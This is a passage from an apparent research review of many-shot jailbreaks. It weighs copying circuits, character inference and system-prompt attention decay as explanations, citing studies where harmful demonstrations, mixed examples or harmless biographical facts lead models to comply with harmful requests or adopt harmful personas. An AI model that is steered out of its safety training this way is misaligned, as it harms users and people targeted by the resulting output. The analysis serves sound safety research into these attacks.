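*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the model has to predict the next word. The first head has copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding "sat" also records that "cat" came just before. The second head, called the induction head, attends from the second "cat" to the position with that record and makes "sat" more probable as the next word. Once the model has written "sat", the same two steps produce "on" and then the rest of the sentence.

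An induction head is formally defined by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, the model can't have memorized the continuation in training. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and make that token more probable (copying). One-layer models have no induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

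Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Every model with more than one layer went through a short phase early in training when induction heads formed and the model suddenly got much better at using its context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the ability to use context. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational, and the researchers call their overall case circumstantial. They measured in-context learning broadly, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

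In a many-shot prompt, literal copying could get the model to start answering instead of refusing, but it could not supply the full answer. The model begins its reply right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Earlier in the prompt, that marker is followed many times by the first words of a compliant answer, so an induction head would make those words more probable. The rest of the answer to a new request appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model would have to write it with its ordinary abilities.

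Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models also contain a "fuzzy" version of the circuit, which matches text by similarity. Given a harmful request, such a circuit would find similar requests earlier in the prompt and produce a similar kind of reply. This possibility weakens one argument from the personality tests. Copying a single word fails on those tests, but a fuzzy head could attend to the most similar earlier statements and copy their answers. The model might then score much better than chance without representing a callous person, and more demonstrations would give the head closer matches.

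### What models take from examples

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the content of demonstrations matters in classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy barely fell when the demonstrations had random labels, so that a glowing film review might be marked "negative". The models benefited mainly from seeing which labels were possible, what sort of text to expect and how to lay out the answer. Replacing the labels with random English words, which hid the possible labels from the models, still worked better than leaving the labels out.

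On this view, a many-shot jailbreak is an easy task. Every answer in the prompt complies, so there is only one possible "label", and a model could learn to comply without learning how answers depend on requests. The personality tests are harder, because knowing the possible labels gets a model only to 50%.

Later studies found that larger models do learn the relation between inputs and labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations and scored the answers against the true ones, so a model that fully adopted the flipped labels would score 0% and one that ignored them would keep its normal accuracy. Larger models were better at adopting the flipped labels. GPT-3 models fell only to chance, so they stopped using the labels' normal meanings without learning the reversed ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language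 models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened this ability and that fine-tuning models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored it.

Small models still fail to learn inverted labels from only a few examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and none of their thousands of predictions was correct under the inverted scheme. But the number of examples matters as well as model size. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that many examples can override biases from pretraining where a few cannot. The 8-billion-parameter model that Bigelow and colleagues tested learned swapped sentiment labels, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than for the personality traits.

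The harmful demonstrations in a many-shot prompt resemble flipped labels because they pair harmful requests with compliance, whereas safety training pairs them with refusals. The flipped-label studies suggest that a prompt can override the trained pairing if the model is large enough or the examples are numerous enough, which fits the many-shot results. The studies don't show whether the model learns anything about the speaker in the process.

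### The same curve on trivia

Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack relies on the same mechanism as in-context learning in general. Their evidence is a power law, C·n^(−k) + K, that fitted both the harmful tasks and six harmless question-answering datasets covering trivia, logic, common sense and popular misconceptions. They ran the harmless datasets on the base model from which Claude 2.0 was trained, so the curve was present before any safety training. The exponent k was also similar across all four categories of harmful requests, despite the large differences in content. If they are right, the attack may be hard to block without damaging in-context learning, which users want.

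Literal copying can't explain the trivia results, because the answer to a new question is normally not in the prompt. The demonstrations can show, for example, that answers are short and have no introduction, which makes a correct answer in that style more probable. Part of the curve on harmless tasks therefore probably reflects how fast the model picks up a format.

The curves for long harmful answers have a similar problem. Anil and colleagues measured the log-probability of one particular answer, summed over all its tokens. If a model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000, a gain of about 9 units of log-probability is enough to make compliance likely. But the plotted values are in the hundreds and seem to fall by tens of units as demonstrations are added. Much of that fall must come from predicting the wording better, which is easier after reading dozens of answers generated by the same model.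 This also complicates the finding that safety training does not change the exponent, since on long answers the exponent may partly describe how fast the model learns a writing style. The one-word personality tests do not have this problem.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given success rate. This pattern does not hold for every task. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues studied an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. A formula with the same exponent for all model sizes fitted the results on datasets of popular misconceptions and school math problems, with size affecting only the level toward which the curve fell. The formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. These findings give little support to either explanation, because a larger model should be better both at recognizing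 what sort of person is speaking and at following an arbitrary pattern.

### A toy model of the curve

Anil and colleagues also worked out how an attention head could produce a power law. Their example is a prompt that pairs banana with yellow, grass with green and blood with red, and ends with sky. In the early layers, the model collects the content of each pair at the pair's last token. In a middle layer, one attention head averages the content of those tokens with equal weight and writes the result at the end of the prompt. The pairs affect the answer only through this average, which the later layers combine with the final question.

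If demonstration i contributes the vector vᵢ, the head's output after n demonstrations is:

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Suppose the demonstrations are random draws whose vectors have mean v and covariance S, a matrix that describes how widely they scatter. Then hₙ scatters around v with covariance S/n. Let f(x + hₙ) be the probability that the attack succeeds, where x represents the final question. A Taylor expansion approximates f near x + v by its slope D and its curvature H:

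f(x + hₙ) ≈ f(x + v) + D·(hₙ − v) + ½(hₙ − v)ᵀH(hₙ − v)

The slope term averages to zero, because hₙ is as likely to miss v in one direction as in the other to this order of approximation: its mean is exactly v. The curvature term depends on squared deviations, which don't cancel, so it leaves a remainder:

average success ≈ f(x + v) + tr(HS)/(2n)

Here tr(HS) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix HS, and it doesn't depend on n. The gap between the success rate and its limit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with k = 1. The published version omits the factor of ½ and calls the expansion first-order although it includes second-order terms, but neither error changes the exponent.

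In the toy model, the exponent is 1 whatever f and v are. This explains why safety training might change the intercept without changing the exponent, but it can't explain why larger models have larger exponents.

The predicted exponent is hard to compare with the measured ones because Anil and colleagues plotted their curves without printing the exponents. For harmful requests, the plotted values between 1 and 64 demonstrations lie between roughly 400 and 560. Even a line from one corner of that range to the other would have a slope of only about 0.08 on log-log axes. The true exponent could be larger, because a high floor K flattens the curve and the plot doesn't show how high the floor is. The curves for the personality questions are much steeper. Their values span about four powers of ten between 2 and 128 demonstrations, so their exponents could be as high as about 2.

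The success rates are a more direct test of the toy model. On deception requests, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 37% of the time after 64 demonstrations and 51% after 128. If the gap between the success rate and its limit shrinks as 1/n, these two figures imply a limit of 66% and a rate of 57% after 205 demonstrations. The measured rate was 73%, so at these lengths the attack was still improving faster than the toy model predicts. (The 61% reported for the defense tests comes from a separate measurement.)

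Another, more basic weakness of the toy model is that a single demonstration already pushes the language model as far, on average, as 200 do, because the average of 200 vectors is no larger than a typical one. More demonstrations only reduce the scatter. If f is an S-shaped curve along a single direction, less scatter raises the success rate when the limit is above 50% and lowers it otherwise. Anil and colleagues present the mechanism as a prototype and leave testing it to future work.

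### Changing the speaker labels

The researchers also tested whether the attack depends on the labels that mark who is speaking. On the insults dataset, they tried swapping the user's label with the assistant's, translating both into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the intercept noticeably but hardly affected the exponent. The attack seemed to work somewhat better with the altered labels, possibly because safety training had used only the normal ones.

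They then looked at the model's activations to see how it handled unfamiliar labels. They averaged the difference between the activations at the user's label and those at the assistant's over 1,000 conversations to get a direction pointing from user to assistant. In other conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange", or "bob" and "helen". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each new label moved toward those of the role it stood for. When the researchers deleted the first user message, so that the conversation opened with the assistant, the activations at each new label were at first closer to those of the wrong role, then moved toward those of the right one.

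A literal induction head can work with any label that the prompt uses consistently, so pure copying is compatible with the stable exponent. But pure copying doesn't explain why the activations at "orange" become like those at the assistant's normal label. The model evidently infers from the conversation which party is speaking and represents this internally. Pure copying therefore doesn't fully describe what the model does with a dialogue, even if copying produces the misbehavior.

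To revise its estimate of the assistant's character, as character inference proposes, a model must first identify which lines belong to the assistant. Here it did so within a few exchanges. The shift in the intercept also fits character inference, since safety training would attach the Assistant character most firmly to the label it used, and a different label would start with a weaker prior. However, the activations distinguish the role of asker from the role of answerer, and the researchers didn't test whether the activations also distinguish a kind assistant from a cruel one. The researchers also measured the activations in ordinary conversations, not in many-shot attacks.

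### Why a power law cannot decide

The appendix with the toy model describes a second source of power laws. Attention heads give some weight to a special token at the start of the text, and this token's share shrinks as the text grows. If the start token contributes the vector v₀ and receives q times as much attention as one demonstration, the head's output is on average:

hₙ = [q/(n + q)]·v₀ + [n/(n + q)]·v

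For large n, the start token's share q/(n + q) shrinks as 1/n, so this mechanism also gives k = 1. Unlike the simple average, it lets the effect of demonstrations accumulate, because each one takes attention from the start token. Anil and colleagues consider the case where q is below 1 and the start token matters little after the first few demonstrations. If q were 100, the start token's share would be 91% after 10 demonstrations, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. On log-log axes, that curve is nearly flat at first and approaches a slope of −1 only at large n. Over a limited range, a researcher could mistake it for a power law with almost any exponent between 0 and 1. The same formula describes attention decay if a system prompt replaces the start token.

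Bayesian updating can lead to the same formula. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner wants to estimate how often a speaker misbehaves. Its prior is as firm as if it had already watched q exchanges and seen misbehavior in a fraction p₀ of them. (Statisticians call this a beta prior.) After n demonstrations that all show misbehavior, its estimate for the next exchange is:

p = [q/(n + q)]·p₀ + [n/(n + q)]·1

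The prior p₀ has the same weight as the start token, and the evidence has the same weight as the demonstrations. For large n, the negative log of p shrinks as 1/n, so this reasoner also produces a power law with k = 1. Someone who saw only the curve could not tell whether a belief about the speaker or the arithmetic of attention produced it.

The version of character inference with just two candidate speakers does not give a power law directly. Once the misbehaving character is well ahead, each further demonstration multiplies the remaining doubt by a constant factor, so the doubt shrinks exponentially. But the published curves are averages over many questions, and the demonstrations may be stronger evidence for some questions than for others. An average of exponentials with different rates can look like a power law. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like or skewed curve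 for positive quantities, the average is exactly:

C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−k)

The constant n₀ sets where the curve starts to bend, and k, which can be any positive number, depends on how the rates are spread. With a floor K added, the formula is the "bounded power law" that Anil and colleagues found more accurate than a plain power law on the psychopathy questions. The formula also includes the start token's share of attention as a special case, with k = 1 and n₀ = q. So even the better-fitting formula is compatible with both Bayesian updating and falling attention to the start token.

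### What the model computes and how it computes it

The matching formulas suggest that character inference and copying circuits may sometimes be two descriptions of the same process. An attention head that weighs a start token against a set of demonstrations can compute a Bayesian estimate. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes what a system computes from the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. For example, a pocket calculator adds numbers by switching transistors, and both descriptions are correct. Similarly, "the model updates its belief about the speaker" could describe what the network computes, while induction heads and similar circuits could be how it does so.

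Bigelow and colleagues hope to connect these levels, but they leave open how a network would carry out the updating. Steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, which suggests that something like the belief is represented in a particular place in the model. When they computed the steering direction from prompts that already contained demonstrations, it changed abruptly after the first demonstration. The new direction also had a weaker effect on the answers when scaled to the same length as the original. This doesn't fit a simple picture in which demonstrations and steering push along one fixed direction, and the researchers can't yet explain it.

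Results on network depth weakly suggest that the two levels are related. In the artificial-language experiments by Arora and colleagues, only networks with three or more layers, rather than one or two, learned from examples in the prompt, and a Bayesian curve described their learning well. This fits a procedure in which one layer uses the results of another, which would need some minimum depth. But the experiments measured only behavior, and many computations other than induction need several layers, so the result doesn't identify the procedure.

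If the two levels of explanation are compatible, switching off induction heads would not be a decisive experiment. A model that infers a character from demonstrations has to read them through attention, and may use those same heads to do it. If it does, switching them off would make the attack fail under either explanation.

Some versions of the two explanations conflict, for example over whether the attack has a ceiling. Under the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, some long enough prompt always succeeds. But a head that averages can't push the model beyond v, however long the prompt is. If safety training changed the later layers so that even v led to a refusal, no number of demonstrations would be enough. Harmful replies from Claude 2.0 had not leveled off at the longest prompts tested, so those results can't show whether a ceiling exists.

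The other disagreement is about what the model carries over from the demonstrations. In the narrow version of pattern imitation, the model copies the kind of reply that similar earlier requests received, so it has nothing to copy if the final request resembles none of them. A model that has taken on a generally harmful character should still comply with that request.

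## Demonstrations that do not match the final request

Researchers can therefore tell a learned trait from a copied pattern by ending the prompt with a request unlike the demonstrations.

A result is stronger evidence for an explanation that predicted it than for one that can only account for it afterwards. This matters most for character inference, because someone can think of a character to fit almost any change in behavior.

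### A different category of harm

Anil and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Claude 2.0. A model without safety training had written about 2,500 questions for each of their four categories of harmful request, based on AI companies' usage policies. The researchers kept the final requests in the deception category and varied the categories of the demonstrations. Demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations about deception.

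They repeated the mixed version for all four categories, each time leaving out the category of the final request. In most categories the attack was weaker than with matching demonstrations, but the share of harmful answers still rose steadily as the prompts got longer. Another part of the team, using separate code and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, also found that variety among the demonstrations matters.

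Attention decay alone can't explain this. With the same number of demonstrations, the discrimination prompts and the mixed prompts put roughly the same amount of text before the final request, but only the mixed prompts worked. Pattern imitation predicted that the effect would shrink when the topics differed, which it did in most categories. It did not predict that three wrong topics would work as well as the right one. Character inference predicted that the effect would carry over if the demonstrations suggested someone harmful in general, but it made no advance prediction about whether a long run of bigoted answers would suggest such a person.

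A Bayesian example shows how variety could matter. Suppose that, besides the Assistant, the model considers a bigot, who gives prejudiced answers but otherwise behaves like the Assistant, and a villain, who helps with anything harmful. Relative to the Assistant, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 for the bigot and 1 to 1,000,000 for the villain. A character who does the sort of thing a demonstration shows is twice as likely to produce that demonstration as one who doesn't.

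| Thirty demonstrations | Assistant | Bigot | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about discrimination | under 0.001% | 99% | 1% |
| Ten about discrimination, twenty about other harms | 0.1% | 0.01% | 99.9% |

The discrimination prompt almost rules out the Assistant, but it fits the bigot and the villain equally well, so the villain stays a hundred times less likely than the bigot however many such examples the attacker adds. The model then refuses a request for help with a fraud, because the bigot would refuse it, as the Assistant would. In the mixed prompt, the bigot is no more likely than the Assistant to give the other twenty answers, so the villain is the only character that all thirty answers make more likely. The numbers are invented, as in the earlier examples.

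Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, also give a Bayesian explanation, but with no bigot in it. Their model has just two modes, safe and harmful, and examples from one category count for less because they repeat each other. For a prompt with only harmful demonstrations, the log odds on the harmful mode are:

L = L₀ + Σ αᵢ − Σ γᵢⱼ

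L₀ is the prior log odds, αᵢ is the evidence from demonstration i, and γᵢⱼ is the overlap between demonstrations i and j. The second sum runs over all pairs. Two examples from the same category overlap more than two from different categories, so a varied prompt has higher log odds.

This formula can hold only for short prompts, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of demonstrations. If every demonstration contributes α and every pair overlaps by γ, adding one more demonstration to a prompt of k changes the log odds by α − kγ. Once k exceeds α/γ, that change is negative, and the formula implies that further examples of misconduct make misconduct less likely. This can't be right, because redundancy can reduce the weight of an example to zero but can't make it evidence for the opposite conclusion.

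If redundancy is the only problem, a long enough run of discrimination examples should eventually weaken refusals on deception too. But if the model has inferred that it is playing a bigot, the success rate on deception requests should level off near zero. Claude 2.0's results look more like the second pattern, though a very slow rise would be hard to distinguish from no rise.

Zhang and colleagues cite a clustering analysis as evidence for two modes. They sorted the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text, into one to four clusters, and two clusters fit best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. But a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies could produce two clusters under any of the three explanations.

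Pattern imitation is also consistent with the original result, because the mixed prompts differed from the discrimination prompts in more than variety. In the samples Anil and colleagues published, the answers about deception and illegal goods are numbered steps, while the answer about discrimination is a short essay defending a prejudice. A circuit that copies from the most similar example would therefore have closer matches for a deception request when the prompt is mixed. Researchers would need to test each of the other categories by itself to separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, because the published single-category test uses only discrimination.

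Fine-tuning studies control for part of this. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) kept the amount of bad training data fixed and spread it over more subjects. Broad misalignment increased, although the model saw less bad data on each subject.

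The same researchers found a small set of directions in the model's activations that were shared across four unrelated subjects and existed before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Fine-tuning on different kinds of misconduct therefore seems to engage a general trait that the model already represents. This makes the villain in the worked example more plausible, but it doesn't show that a long prompt engages the same directions.

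### A general habit of complying

A varied prompt might also work because the model imitates compliance in general. If so, harmless examples should help the attack, since the assistant complies in those too.

Dai and Patel (2026) tested this on four open models in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They filled prompts with up to 128 demonstrations, a mix of ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with compliant ones. They then asked 1,404 harmful questions from other datasets and counted how often the model complied.

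The first experiment kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and changed the mix of harmless and harmful examples. If the models learned only to comply, the mix would make no difference, but it affected all four. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples. GPT-OSS-20B refused most requests whatever the prompt contained, but the mix still made a small, statistically significant difference in its longer prompts.

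Next, the researchers kept the harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones in front of them. They summarized the results with the equation:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless (benign) demonstrations. If harmless demonstrations have no effect, β₂ is zero. It was −0.18 for Llama and −0.20 for Gemma, so according to this fit, 31 harmless demonstrations roughly halve those models' odds of compliance. For OLMo it was indistinguishable from zero, and for GPT-OSS it was slightly positive, at 0.03.

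Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma read the harmless examples as signs of a helpful and harmless assistant. Character inference is consistent with this effect, but it would also be consistent with no effect, because a villain may answer a cooking question just as the Assistant does. The averaging attention head from the toy model of Anil and colleagues also predicts less misconduct, because harmless examples pull the average away from it. Copying from the most similar example predicts almost no effect, as in OLMo, because the harmless requests don't resemble the final one. Attention decay predicted that extra text would weaken refusals, but in two models it strengthened them, which counts against attention decay unless the text was also diluting the harmful examples.

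In all the models except GPT-OSS, harmful examples also had more influence near the end of the prompt than near the beginning. An exact Bayesian reasoner would ignore the order, but a model could infer a character and still give more weight to recent evidence. A copying circuit could also favor recent text.

A general habit of complying does seem to exist at one stage of training. Dai and Patel repeated the test on earlier versions of OLMo. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests (β₂ = 0.09), but this effect disappeared after direct preference optimization. Apparently, the model didn't distinguish cooperating from doing harm until then. What a model learns from a prompt therefore depends partly on its training, so results from one model may not apply to another.

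The researchers also tested whether copying the form of an answer leads the model to comply. They began every example answer with the same phrase, which was a neutral label in one version and an expression of willingness to help in another. Llama often copied the phrase but still refused. With the neutral label, 87% of its refusals included the phrase, compared with 52% with the willing phrase. Gemma copied the willing phrase in about half of its compliant answers and almost never in its refusals.

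This weakens the simplest copying account, in which the model reproduces the opening of a compliant answer and then has to keep complying. Llama reproduced the opening, but that did not commit it to complying. In Gemma, the decision to refuse seems to come first and override the demonstrated format. Explanations based on more abstract imitation are unaffected, since a model could copy the choice to comply separately from the wording.

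### Harmless text that works as well as harmful text

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Anil and colleagues. They tested open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) on 50 harmful requests and varied the material that filled the prompts. Examples from different categories of harm worked about equally well, and a varied set had no consistent advantage. Harmless questions and answers did as well as harmful ones on some models, and better on the Llama models. Ordinary prose and meaningless filler also matched or beat harmful examples on some models.

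Taken at face value, these results favor attention decay, the only one of the three explanations that predicted a large effect from harmless filler. Kim and colleagues concluded that context length matters more than content. They also suggested that models develop a general tendency to respond regardless of content, a compliance habit that Dai and Patel later tested.

However, most of the runs opened with an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave, so the filler didn't have to supply a reason. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models largely resisted until the context was close to its maximum length. If the instruction has already assigned the model a bad character, the examples add little information about that character, and their topic might well make no difference.

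The effect of length was also irregular. With a malicious instruction, the success rate rose at first, fell as the context grew, and rose again near the maximum. Attention decay predicts that safety behavior weakens steadily. The success rate could have fallen because the malicious instruction lost influence, but the later rise would then need another cause. Kim and colleagues connect the fall to a general decline in how well models use long contexts, which isn't specific to safety. Comparing two kinds of text at a single length can also mislead, since the success rate may be rising for one and falling for the other.

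Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, as both character inference and pattern imitation predict. Tuning made it more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Llama 3.1's developers had trained it specifically against many-shot jailbreaks, so it may have learned to treat a page of harmful examples as a cue to refuse. In that case, harmless examples are more effective against the tuned model partly because its training did not cover them.

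Dai and Patel's results on the same tuned model support this more limited reading. They presented the demonstrations as earlier turns of an ordinary conversation, without a malicious instruction, and harmful examples produced more compliance than harmless ones. The two studies also judged answers differently. Dai and Patel counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, while Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the attack had succeeded.

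The disagreement about variety remains unresolved. Kim and colleagues point out that they used public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new examples. A safety-trained model may already have learned to recognize the public examples, which would explain why neither their topic nor their variety mattered much. Nobody has tested this by running both kinds of examples through the same models.

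### Bad advice on one subject, misconduct on others

The experiments so far end with a harmful request and count refusals. Other tests end with an innocent question, so any harm in the answer must come from the model. Afonin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether emergent misalignment, known from fine-tuning, can also arise from a prompt. They gave three leading models of the time examples of bad advice on one subject, then asked open-ended questions on other subjects. With 64 examples, between 2% and 17% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. With 256 examples, the highest rate was 58%.

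Character inference predicted this spread to other subjects, because someone who gives reckless advice on one subject is probably reckless about others. Copying from similar examples did not predict it, since the final question resembled none of them. Imitation of a broader rule, such as "give bad advice", would also fit the result. Attention decay could explain a loss of caution, but a long prompt alone is no reason to expect models to volunteer harmful views.

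The researchers also had the models reason step by step before answering. In 67.5% of the misaligned cases, the written reasoning justified the harmful answer by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona. This directly supports character inference, since nothing in the question asked for a persona. The evidence is limited, though, because models don't always write down what determined their answers, and being asked to reason may itself prompt a model to look for a role that makes sense of the examples. The figure also covers only misaligned answers, so it doesn't show how often a model recognized a reckless persona but didn't adopt it.

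These results are compatible with the failure of the discrimination prompts, which were also narrow, because the two kinds of example suggest different people. Someone who writes a prejudiced essay on request reveals little about how they treat people who ask for help. An adviser who gives dangerous answers to sincere questions is careless or malicious toward the person asking, and this trait applies to almost any conversation. The outcomes also differ, since giving an unpleasant answer to an open question is a smaller step than complying with a request that safety training specifically covers.

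### Harmless facts about a harmful person

In the experiments on bad advice, the model could still have been imitating the misconduct in the prompt. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used demonstrations that contained no misconduct. These were questions and answers about someone's life, such as where he was born and what music he likes. Each answer is true of Adolf Hitler but harmless by itself, and none gives his name. After about ten of these demonstrations, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler.

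The researchers then asked five questions unrelated to Hitler's biography, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question in a separate conversation containing the same facts, repeated this 20 times, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Llama's average score fell from about 92 to about 53 as it identified as Hitler more often. It did so half the time after about six facts, and the rate rose along an S-shaped curve that the belief equation of Bigelow and colleagues fitted well.

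The five questions easily bring out a persona. One asks the model to choose historical figures for a dinner party, and a model playing Hitler is very likely to choose badly. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell only from about 91 to 74, because many of the questions, especially those about AI and society, were less likely to bring out the persona. GPT-4.1 also came to identify as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80, so a model can adopt an identity without adopting all of the behavior that goes with it.

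Character inference predicted this result, which is the clearest success for any of the three explanations. The examples contain no misconduct to copy and no political opinions. A circuit that matches the final question to similar earlier ones would find only small talk about childhood and music. Pattern imitation could cover the result if we defined the pattern as "keep answering as the same person", but it would then include a character and no longer differ from character inference.

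A later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec makes it unlikely that a long run of personal questions and answers disturbs a model's safety training regardless of whom the facts describe. They tested nine personas on thirteen models, which typically needed three to ten facts to identify as the figure half the time. When the facts described harmless figures, the models fully adopted the identity with almost no misalignment. With harmful figures, they expressed the figure's characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. Since misalignment depended on the person described, neither the question-and-answer format nor the amount of text can be the main cause.

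*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a more direct control for format and length. The study examined what a model represents as true, as distinct from what it says. It compared false statements that people of a historical figure's era believed with false statements on the same topics that they didn't believe. When Llama 3.3 70B took on the figure's persona, its truth scores held up better for the statements that people of the era believed. The gap was 0.88 with facts about the figure's life, but only 0.33 and 0.36 with two sets of neutral facts of the same length in the same chat format. Facts about other historical figures also had a smaller effect than facts about the right one. So the content of the facts matters, although roughly 40% of the gap also appeared with neutral facts.

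Berczi and colleagues also found cases where the method failed. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona even with 90 examples, although they came from a study in which fine-tuning on narrow data had changed models broadly. Berczi and colleagues think that a prompt can only bring out a character the model has already learned well, and that a list of dishes does not identify a particular character. This agrees with the results of Xie and colleagues, whose small networks failed on concepts absent from their training. The explanation came after the results, so to turn it into a prediction, researchers would need to measure how well a model has learned each character before running the test.

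Another of their experiments complicates the idea of a single belief about who is speaking. They mixed facts about Hitler with answers typical of an AI assistant, and put formatting markers around only one of the two kinds. When the markers surrounded the Hitler facts, the model answered a marked final question as Hitler almost every time, but answered an unmarked one in a way closer to the normal assistant. Moving the markers to the assistant's answers reversed this. A model with a single estimate of the speaker would have blended the two characters or chosen the likelier one for both kinds of question. To produce these results, it would need a separate estimate for each format. Pattern imitation explains the results more easily, since a circuit that matches similar text would match the markers too. But that explanation is incomplete without an account of how the marked facts influence answers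 on subjects they don't mention.

The models may also know that they are playing a part. In an online reply to a reader, Berczi wrote that the models realize the user wants them to adopt a persona and try to work out which one, so the effect is "largely role-play". This is still character inference, but the Assistant could remain the speaker and take part in what looks like a guessing game without losing track of who it is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* supports this interpretation. It reports that role-play changes what a model says more than what it represents as true, while the fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment also changes its underlying beliefs.

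The distinction matters for jailbreaks because an Assistant who is playing a part could still refuse a request for real harm. The five main questions are about opinions and wishes, so the answers can't show whether the persona would also give dangerous instructions. Testing this would require combining the biographical facts with the harmful requests that Anil and colleagues used.

### Yes and no answers to nonsense

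In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Radmard (2025) tested whether a persona can pass through text that, unlike biographical facts, describes nobody. Radmard instructed a model to be either aligned or misaligned in one area, such as medical advice, and had it answer some safety questions in that role. Radmard then asked it nonsensical yes-or-no questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" The two personas differed slightly in how likely they were to say yes to each question.

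Radmard chose the questions on which the two personas differed most and gave each one the answer that the misaligned persona favored more than the aligned one did. A second list paired the same questions with the answers the aligned persona favored. Radmard then put each list into a separate new context, without the original instruction or any of the advice, and measured the probability the model assigned to prewritten aligned and misaligned answers to safety questions. The baseline was a context where the yes and no answers were random.

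In Mistral Small 24B, answers from the misaligned persona usually made misaligned advice more probable. The effect also spread between areas. For example, a list of answers from a persona that gave bad medical advice could affect advice on sports. The persona apparently mattered more than the topic. The results in Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent. Only the lists from the medical persona reliably affected all areas, and no list had much effect on financial advice.

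Character inference predicted that even faint traces of a speaker would count as evidence, although few people would have expected traces this faint to be enough. Attention decay can't explain the difference between the two lists, because they have the same questions and nearly the same length. Copying from similar examples can't explain it either, because a question about teaspoons doesn't resemble a request for medical advice. A weaker form of pattern imitation might explain it. If one persona said yes more often than the other, the model could continue in that agreeable or contrary manner without inferring anything about safety.

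The measured effects are shifts in probability, and Radmard deliberately amplified them by selecting the most revealing questions. They show that the channel exists, but not that it would change what a model writes in an ordinary conversation. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes the effect to the model's tendency to stay consistent with the persona it infers from its earlier answers. This explanation fits less well with what happened when Radmard removed the persona instruction before asking the nonsense questions but left the dangerous advice in place, because Mistral's answers then made later advice safer. Radmard suggests that the model, given a context with dangerous advice it had no reason to give, adopted a defensive persona and passed that on instead. Character inference could explain this result or its opposite equally well.

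## Attention decay: the fading influence of the system prompt

Researchers can test the attention decay explanation directly in open models, where they can read and alter the attention weights.

### The system prompt's share of attention

Suppose the context has t tokens, the system prompt takes up the first P of them, and an attention head gives token i the weight aᵢ. The prompt's share of that head's attention is:

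π(t) = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_P

A head that weighted all tokens equally would have π(t) = P/t, so a 200-token prompt would receive 20% of the attention at 1,000 tokens and 2% at 10,000. But heads can favor the prompt. If each prompt token receives r times as much weight as any other token, the share becomes:

π(t) = rP / (rP + t − P)

With r = 20, the same prompt receives 83% of the attention at 1,000 tokens, 29% at 10,000 and 4% at 100,000. Weighting the instructions more heavily by a constant factor delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. To keep the share steady, a head would have to increase that factor as the conversation gets longer.

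Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proved a general version of this. A standard transformer computes attention from scores that can't exceed a fixed limit, so a fixed prompt's share of attention must eventually shrink at least as fast as 1/t. However, this may happen only at enormous context lengths. In the early layers of Pythia-160m, a small open model, scores after training typically vary enough that one token can receive over ten million times the weight of another. With a spread that large, the theorem guarantees nothing at practical context lengths, so researchers have to measure how fast π(t) falls in a real model.

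### Two chatbots in conversation

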